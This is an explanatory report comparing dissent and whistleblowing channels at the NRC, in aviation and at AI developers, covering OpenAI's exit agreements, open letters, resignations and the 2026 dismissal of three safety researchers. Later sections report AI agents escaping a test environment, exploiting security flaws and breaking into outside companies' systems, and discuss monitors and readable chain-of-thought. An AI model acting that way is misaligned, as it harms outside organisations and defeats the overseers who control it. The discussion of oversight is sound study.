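|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company's programme | 96 | 199 |
| Of these, substantiated | 53 | 109 |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Of these, substantiated so far | 14 | 10 |
| Still open at the NRC | 21 | 24 |

A rising number of complaints could mean that the plant had become more dangerous or that people had become less afraid to complain. The NRC's staff did not treat the many allegations alone as a sign of failure, because managers had been urging employees to speak up and the same thing had happened at other recovering plants. The company was also receiving far more concerns than the agency was, which suggested to the staff that employees were willing to go to their employer. The company substantiated about 55 percent of the concerns it received in both years, so the extra ones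 were apparently no more frivolous than the earlier ones.

Other measures were weaker. The consultants reported that 88 percent of the people they contacted would use the concerns programme again, but that group excluded anyone who had been too frightened to use it at all. By the spring of 1998, the consultants had made about 111 recommendations. They fully accepted the company's response to only 43, and another 40 needed further evaluation.

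The commissioners authorised the restart of Unit 3 in June 1998. In January 1999 Travers recommended ending the outside oversight, though he saw "some fragility" in the new arrangements. The commissioners accepted his recommendation. The consultants had remarked on the extraordinary resources the company was spending on openness while its reactors were closed. The company would have less reason to spend them once the plant was earning money again.

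### Dissent inside the regulator

An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft decision can file a *non-concurrence*, a written objection that managers must answer before the decision is final. Once the agency has taken a position, the employee can file a *differing professional opinion*. The NRC (2015) allows such opinions on technical, legal and policy questions, so the procedure covers the lawful policy disagreements that the Whistleblower Protection Act mostly leaves out.

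A programme manager first checks that the opinion qualifies and sends it to the head of the office whose position is in dispute. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the office head appoints a panel of at least three people, one of whom the filer can nominate. The panel meets the filer, writes down what the dispute is about, investigates and makes a recommendation. The office head then decides, ideally within 120 days of accepting the case. The filer can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff. Afterwards the NRC publishes a summary and, if the filer asks, can release the main records.

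The weakness is that the office head rules on a challenge to their own office. The appeal goes to someone more senior, as in NASA's procedure for dissenting opinions, but that person also runs the organisation that took the disputed position.

Few people use the procedure. Staff filed 28 opinions between 2004 and late 2014 and withdrew one, and managers decided 24 (NRC, 2014). The agency's account does not include the number of cases that filers won. The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. The survey left out filers who had quit, and they might have been less content.

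The wider staff were more nervous. Only 15 percent said they would be unwilling to file, but 18 percent thought that filing could affect their careers and 46 percent were unsure, leaving about a third who were not worried. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found that staff feared reprisals.

An internal study that leaked a few years later was more alarming. Every filer who answered a 2016 survey reported exclusion from work and missed promotions, according to Utility Dive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* concedes that the published figures could reflect a single reply, but reports that more than one filer had privately told its author of bad consequences. A broader survey in 2015 is better evidence, and only 68 percent of employees in it said they could raise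 any concern without fear of retaliation.

In 2019 the NRC was still considering how its own staff should report retaliation, decades after it forbade plant owners to retaliate. The procedure still had problems in June 2025, when former commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to improve it at a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

### Peck and Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a plant on the California coast. In 2011 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, sent the NRC a new study of the local geology. Peck first filed a non-concurrence, and then, in July 2013, a *Differing Professional Opinion*. In it he said that three nearby faults could shake the plant much harder than the earthquake used to set its safe-shutdown design, and he recommended shutting down both reactors until the company obtained an amended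 licence.

He complained that the NRC was not enforcing the plant's licence as written, and he thought the same could happen with floods or any other hazard. He did not claim that the plant was about to fail in an earthquake. In emails released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, he wrote that he assumed all the seismic calculations were correct.

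Peck also warned that one proposed panel member worked in the same division as the specialist most responsible for the NRC's position. Peck said that specialist had reported him to the inspector general. The inspector general cleared Peck. The proposed member did not join the panel, but another person from the division did.

The office head took 302 days to decide, against the target of 120, and ruled against Peck. The panel had concluded that the newly discovered Shoreline fault would not shake the plant harder than its design and licensing already allowed for. Peck appealed and lost again, 77 days after the NRC accepted the appeal. New Times reported that Mark Satorius, the executive director, told him he had defined the licence too narrowly. Peck had relied on a method from the original licence application and left out a later evaluation of the Hosgri fault, which is larger than the Shoreline.

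The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* sided with Peck and argued that neither the company nor the NRC had an adequate legal basis for running the plant. Because the two sides disagreed mainly about which documents made up the licence, decades without an earthquake would not settle the question. When Peck lost the dispute, he was still employed at the NRC as an instructor.

### Whether a channel changes anything

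A critic could say that the procedure neutralized Peck's dissent. He spent more than a year on the process, the reactors kept running, and the NRC could say that it had heard him. The people interviewed for *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) largely agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. That is a reasonable courtesy to employees, but procedures that never changed a decision would do little to reassure people living near a reactor.

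Dissenters are often wrong, so a good procedure would not always give them what they ask for. The NRC substantiated roughly a quarter of the allegations about Millstone that it received and closed in 1996 and 1997. If that share is typical, most allegations are not substantiated, but enough are to justify checking them all. Nobody can say whether the NRC rejects too many differing opinions without knowing how many it has upheld and whether outside experts would have agreed.

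Peck at least got a reasoned reply that other experts could read and dispute, whereas an official put Szilard's petition to Truman in a secret file.

### Why NASA holds pilots' reports

Aviation deals with the fear of punishment differently, by hiding the reporter's name from the regulator. After an airliner crashed in 1974, investigators found that people in the industry had not been sharing what they knew about hazards, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. The FAA wanted pilots to report their mistakes, but it could also suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. Martin writes in an account for pilots that the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

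Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names of people and companies before it shares what it has learned, and the FAA may not use a report to discipline the person who sent it (NASA, 2021). These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

A pilot who reports a violation can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of it in some other way. The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the punishment if the pilot meets certain conditions. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the pilot must, among other conditions, have sent the report within ten days and have no violation on record from the previous five years, and the incident must not show that the pilot is unfit to fly. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

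This works well for mistakes that many people make, because a report about a confusing runway sign could have come from any of hundreds of pilots. It would have helped Peck less, because his colleagues would have recognised his argument without his name on it. He also wanted a decision about one plant, and NASA cannot order anyone to shut a reactor or ground an aircraft.

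## AI developers since 2024: exit agreements, open letters and resignations

In 2024 researchers at AI developers had no agency comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where nuclear engineers can take a concern if they distrust a plant's owner. Those who left OpenAI also stood to lose a great deal of money if they criticised it. Some researchers spoke out anyway, in open letters and public resignations. By 2026 more than a thousand employees had signed a warning about the pace of AI development, and this time OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

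### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value. Equity *vests* when an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and people who leave a company normally keep what has vested. Companies that want departing employees to promise silence usually offer them extra severance pay. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity from those who refused.

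OpenAI's exit papers included a general release containing a non-disparagement agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, she wrote that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

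OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign their exit agreements, although their original contracts had allowed 60. It extended the deadline for people who objected, but most gave in, according to a second Vox article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When some protested about the threat to their equity, OpenAI warned that it could exclude people from future *tender offers*, which are share sales that the company arranges. Employees could generally sell their shares only in these sales because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so anyone excluded might be unable to turn their shares into cash.

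Signers could not mention the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether former staff were silent because they were content or because they had signed. Some people suggested that everyone in the field state on a personal website that they were under no secret agreement, and delete the statement if they ever signed one.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, appears to have been the first departing employee to refuse to sign the exit agreement. He estimated that the equity he was giving up would have made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, with the equity included in the total. He added that his family was doing fine.

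In return he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still prevented him from disclosing some of what he knew. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

People who discussed Kokotajlo's decision online asked whether he could have done more good by signing the agreement and giving the money away. One reply was that someone who had secretly promised not to criticise a major AI developer should not hold a leading position in AI safety or policy, since others might mistake their silence for approval. But what he later said about OpenAI's products was fairly modest. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint from him in the *New York Times*, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in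 its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. His refusal to sign mattered more than his later comments because it helped to expose the agreement. Exposing it benefited everyone else who left, though he could hardly have counted on that when he refused.

### The reversal and the complaint to the SEC

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February. Vox then published exit papers with the old terms, signed by the chief operating officer as late as 29 April. It also published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to reclaim equity.

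A busy executive may sign documents without reading them closely, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the terms. It is harder to explain why the company kept using them for two months after noticing them. OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, but this is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because a threat that makes nearly everyone sign seldom has to be carried out.

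Later in May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except for mutual ones, in which the company had promised not to criticise the employee. These terms would let Kokotajlo keep both his equity and his freedom to criticise. Critics replied that a letter was not a new contract and did not guarantee that anyone could take part in future tender offers.

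Even when a company makes no threats, former employees can remain financially tied to it for a long time. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho in July, when he had just founded a company and could not yet sell his vested OpenAI equity. He called it a "huge proportion of my net worth" and said he was worried about what would happen to it. He did not say this affected what he was willing to say about OpenAI, but someone in his position has a reason to want its shares to keep their value.

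Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and bars agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. In a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024, they asked the agency to enforce those rules against OpenAI, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy, and a month later he wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures to the government (Grassley 2024). OpenAI's promises in May had mostly concerned what departing employees could say in public, but the complaint was about what staff could tell regulators, and covered employment contracts as well as exit papers. Like Gulden at ExxonMobil, the whistleblowers turned to a law written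 for investors because it offered them some protection.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024). It argued that AI companies knew far more than the public about the risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to tell governments. Employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, it argued, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside the companies. Whistleblower laws were of limited help because they focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Such laws are of similarly limited help to a nutritionist who objects to a lawful sales strategy.

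The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Allow current and former staff to raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
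4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because employees would decide for themselves when the other processes had failed. The signers accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed, so a company that disliked the fourth principle could make it largely unnecessary by adopting the second, which calls for such a process.

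Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda of DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). DeepMind did not immediately respond. The hotline met part of the second demand, but neither the hotline nor the committee was independent of the company whose decisions were in question.

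Platformer's writer sympathised with the signers but found the letter thin, complaining that people who sign such letters rarely connect their general fears to particular products or decisions, or explain what safe development would look like. The signers said their contracts forbade them from giving details. Outsiders couldn't tell whether they were holding back serious evidence or had little to hold back. An independent body could have found out by hearing the details in confidence.

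### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He returned within five days, and most of the old board left. This was one of the largest acts of open dissent in any of these cases, but the employees who opposed the board were also supporting their chief executive. Many also had a financial motive, since the company's commercial prospects under Altman could, according to Platformer, make their equity worth millions.

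Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, refused to sign the employees' letter calling for the board to resign. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. In a podcast interview, he said he had written a memo criticizing the company's cybersecurity.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a valid rule against sharing information and enforce it more strictly against someone who has annoyed his managers. OSHA tested a similar explanation from ExxonMobil by asking whether the company had ever disciplined anyone else for the same breach. The public accounts of Aschenbrenner's dismissal do not show whether his employer had.

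Aschenbrenner had little company, unlike his colleagues, who had acted together in very large numbers in 2023. In June 2024, about two months after his dismissal, he published a 165-page paper on where he thought AI was heading and what dangers it posed. In May, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling future AI systems, had both resigned. Leike said the company was not on track to be ready for the safety problems of its next models.

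### Pacing the Frontier

By the summer of 2026 employees' worries had spread well beyond safety teams. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. A week later employees of several AI developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

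*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains a copy of the list of signers made that day, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed, based on slightly later counts.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers | Estimated share of staff |
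|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

The estimates of the share of staff who signed are rough, because Trask took employee numbers from LinkedIn. Google's share may also be too high, since he appears to have counted signers from all of Google but compared them with the staff of DeepMind alone. Even so, Anthropic's employees were clearly the most likely to sign. People who worry about AI may be more likely to choose Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-minded developer. Its staff may also have felt free, or obliged, to sign once they saw that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had done so.

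Senior people at other companies also signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta, Shengjia Zhao. Three signers of the 2024 letter signed again. Nanda was still at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, former OpenAI employees, had moved to Anthropic. Signing the earlier letter had not prevented Saunders and Ziegler, at least, from working at another AI developer.

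### Whether an endorsed letter is dissent

Both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

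Employees of either company who signed were therefore conforming rather than dissenting, even if they sincerely agreed with what they signed. This is less clear at Google and Meta, where senior colleagues had signed but reports of the launch mention no endorsement by the company. Employees who signed there went further than their employer had, but they did not oppose any decision it had made.

The statement was also easy for a company to support. It made a request of the government and criticised no employer, and any limits that followed would bind rivals too. Axios describes the companies' position as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In such a dilemma, two developers would both be safer if both slowed down, but one that slowed alone would lose its customers to the other, so both keep racing even though they would prefer an agreement. If that is right, asking the government for a way to coordinate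 is sensible, and a company can endorse the request in good faith.

The same reasoning can excuse a company from doing what it could do alone. Altman said that the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so a developer can slow down alone for at least a while. An employee who wanted the company to do more of that would be disagreeing with its strategy, but the statement did not show how many signers held that view. The Decoder notes that the signers disagreed with one another. Some signers' comments on the website went well beyond the text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

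Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. The engineers would look bad, he added, if they began a joint statement by praising the bridge's benefits. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was greater than the signers had written but thought, probably rightly, that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The mild wording attracted chief scientists and a chief executive, which made the statement hard for politicians to dismiss, but it also means that readers can infer little from a signature about what the signer thinks of their own employer.

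The statement still helped with the problem Morrison and Milliken described, in which nobody knows how many colleagues share a concern. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, said he had signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. An employee who had kept quiet for fear of seeming eccentric could now find hundreds of colleagues on a public list. Yet nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, and others may have doubted that their employer's approval would last.

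In another letter from 2026, described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, employees wanted limits on military uses of AI while Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the others would give in. This letter was closer to dissent, because the signers were asking their employers to turn down a deal the companies might want.

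### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee and resigned about six weeks later, in early September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on social media that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

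Coxon objected to a lawful strategy and to his employer's argument for it. Many Manhattan Project scientists had accepted a similar argument when they joined to build the bomb before Germany did. Rotblat quit when he learned that the Germans were not building one. Anthropic's rivals, by contrast, were racing, but Coxon argued that this did not make it responsible to join them. He was also free to say why he was leaving, which security officers had forbidden Rotblat to do. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

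Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who led its research on *alignment* (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees at AI developers were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

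Hubinger's estimate was high but not eccentric. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from advances in AI at 5 percent, or at 10 percent when asked specifically about people losing control of AI. In the earlier cases, employees rarely made such statements publicly. At Exxon, Cohen's warning of a possible catastrophe stayed in an internal memo for decades.

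AI developers often describe their own technology as dangerous, and sceptics suspect them of doing so to make their products seem more powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a marketing stunt, and his resignation makes that motive less likely. A current employee's general warning about AI may fit the company's own message. Hubinger went further and criticised Anthropic's readiness, saying that it had no plan. In the posts that Nolan quotes, neither Hubinger nor Marks called on the company to stop.

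Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately commented on Coxon's resignation. Anthropic had recently said that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, and both companies had paused some training after their models broke into outside systems. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Anthropic had not dismissed Hubinger or Marks by the time Nolan's article appeared. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October raised the question of how much dissent the company would tolerate from its staff.

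## OpenAI in 2026: internal warnings and three dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can work on their own for long periods, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI then added no security measures. The New York Times revealed the exchange that September in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, after its reporters had seen the messages.

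Like Pierson at Boeing, the two employees took their concern to people who could act on it but who also had a schedule to meet. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He conceded "a need to move faster" on security, and the newspaper reports no denial of the exchange. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its account should be read with some care. Its article also paraphrases the emails, so readers cannot tell how specific the emails were or whether the senders wanted the tests stopped.

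Other evidence also suggests that the monitoring was weak. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company said at the end of October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. The people who built those monitors presumably already knew about the attack, so the replay may overstate what better monitoring would have caught in July.

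### Three researchers and a disputed design

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. They focused especially on the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. An engineer who reads this text may find, for example, that an agent is planning to cheat on a test. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that AI developers should keep the chain of thought readable. Wang and senior people from several developers were co-authors.

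In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

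Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, but Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

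Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She had coined the term "pacing" and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI is unlikely to have dismissed her for signing, because it had endorsed the statement and, by the researchers' count, 394 of its employees had signed it.

The three held views close to OpenAI's stated position on readable reasoning. Pachocki had said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race into designs nobody could monitor. Their clearest disagreement with the company was over how much outsiders should learn, whereas the Chicago physicists and the Thiokol engineers each opposed a particular decision.

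### The leak investigation

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

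A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. In a statement on 1 October, quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

OpenAI's public statements are general, and most of the specific charges against the researchers are known from their own accounts of what the company told them when it dismissed them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the charges in interviews, in posts on X and in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

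| Subject | The charge | The answer | What neither side has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked model designs | OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets to an outside researcher | All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak | Evidence of who the source was |
| Korbak's contact with outsiders | He used "unsanctioned channels"; OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The policy in force at the time, and the messages |
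| Balesni's contact with outsiders | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had authorisation, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The authorisation, and what he shared |
| An executive's email | Wang opened it repeatedly; OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Records of her access and of her requests to remove it |
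| Other violations | The three broke policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators | They never received a written explanation | Any description of these violations |

### Weighing the two accounts

Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but his answer does not settle whether he could use Signal to do so when OpenAI had its own messaging system. Because the messages disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets, much as nobody could check the files that Burch had deleted at ExxonMobil.

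The charge against Wang is harder to understand. If OpenAI did not mind her having access, it presumably objected to how often she used that access or what she did with what she read, but it has not said which. Wang says in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. OpenAI promised in the same week to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Wang's account describes such a mistake, so unless OpenAI has evidence of something worse, it was less forgiving than it claims.

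The researchers wrote that the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits, which is a reasonable argument that they had little motive to leak the story. News that OpenAI had gained power from a less readable design would encourage rivals to copy it, a worry Pachocki also voiced. This does not prove their innocence, since someone might leak such a story hoping for a public outcry.

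OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private and that arguing in public would resolve nothing. Many employers would say the same, and it may be protecting information about the researchers as well as about itself. But the researchers say it gave them nothing in writing, which privacy does not explain. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR the violations went beyond work with evaluators. An accusation this vague damages a person's reputation without giving them anything specific to answer.

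The order of events partly supports OpenAI, because the investigation followed a leak rather than a complaint about safety. Any company would want to know who had disclosed its most valuable designs. But ExxonMobil's search for a leaker also ended in the dismissal of two critics, and its explanation did not persuade OSHA. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks in 2024. That could mean the company punishes leaks consistently, or that it investigates critics first.

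The public record does not show whether the three broke a rule that was in force, whether their objections influenced the decision to dismiss them, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct. Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs for putting safety first, which OpenAI flatly denies. To settle the dispute, an investigator would need the written policies, the findings of the leak inquiry and a record of how the company had treated similar breaches.

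### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on safety, and they made three recommendations:

1. Keep the promise that Altman had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and do not use the dismissals as a pretext for withdrawing from such work.
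2. Preserve the ability to monitor the most capable models, and do not go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety depends on it.
3. Keep supporting open discussion between the company's safety researchers and those outside, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

In a memo to staff on 7 October, a day before the letter became public, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" supported the recommendations and did not dismiss employees for raising concerns. A longer statement two days later, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says that the company had championed the three researchers' voices. It adds that safety debates happen every day at OpenAI and are often highly critical.

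Agreeing required little of the company, since it had already made public commitments on evaluators and monitoring. The request for clear rules was new, but the statement contains none and says only that many OpenAI researchers already work productively with outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November and that the three former employees considered these a retreat from Altman's promise.

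Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. One rumour concerned a memo to the board, which, according to the letter, OpenAI had never raised with them. These reports are plausible, but they come from the people OpenAI dismissed. There is no public survey of OpenAI's staff like Boeing's on undue pressure, and there are no public interviews like those at Millstone, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees are afraid.

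### Rules that change during the work

The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Employees in that position cannot look up what they may tell outsiders, so they have to infer it from what colleagues do and what managers tolerate, both of which can change after a leak. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month was now a reason for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would be guessing "where the line is".

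A manager who enforces a written rule has to name the rule and say how the employee broke it. Without a written rule, any contact that later looks unwise can count as a breach of trust. The employee also has trouble showing that the company singled him out, because there is no standard for comparing his treatment with anyone else's. Cautious people will then say less than the company would have allowed, and an auditor who deals with them may miss things that nobody meant to hide.

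Safety information about AI is especially awkward in this respect because it can also be a trade secret. Suppose a researcher tells an auditor that a new model writes down a tenth as many reasoning steps as the previous one. The auditor needs this information to judge whether monitoring still works, but it would also give a rival a clue to the model's design. If a rule permits safety concerns and forbids disclosing trade secrets, the researcher can't tell from it whether to speak. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter left the same difficulty because it also made an exception for trade secrets.

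Anthropic set a clearer rule in October 2026, saying that its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak. The rule would keep METR from some of the facts Balesni was most worried about, but employees can at least follow it. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen every question in a new kind of investigation, but it could have named someone to approve doubtful disclosures in writing, preferably someone with no responsibility for the incident.

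### Congress and California

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of people they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. Among their 11 sets of questions, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Full answers would supply much of the missing evidence.

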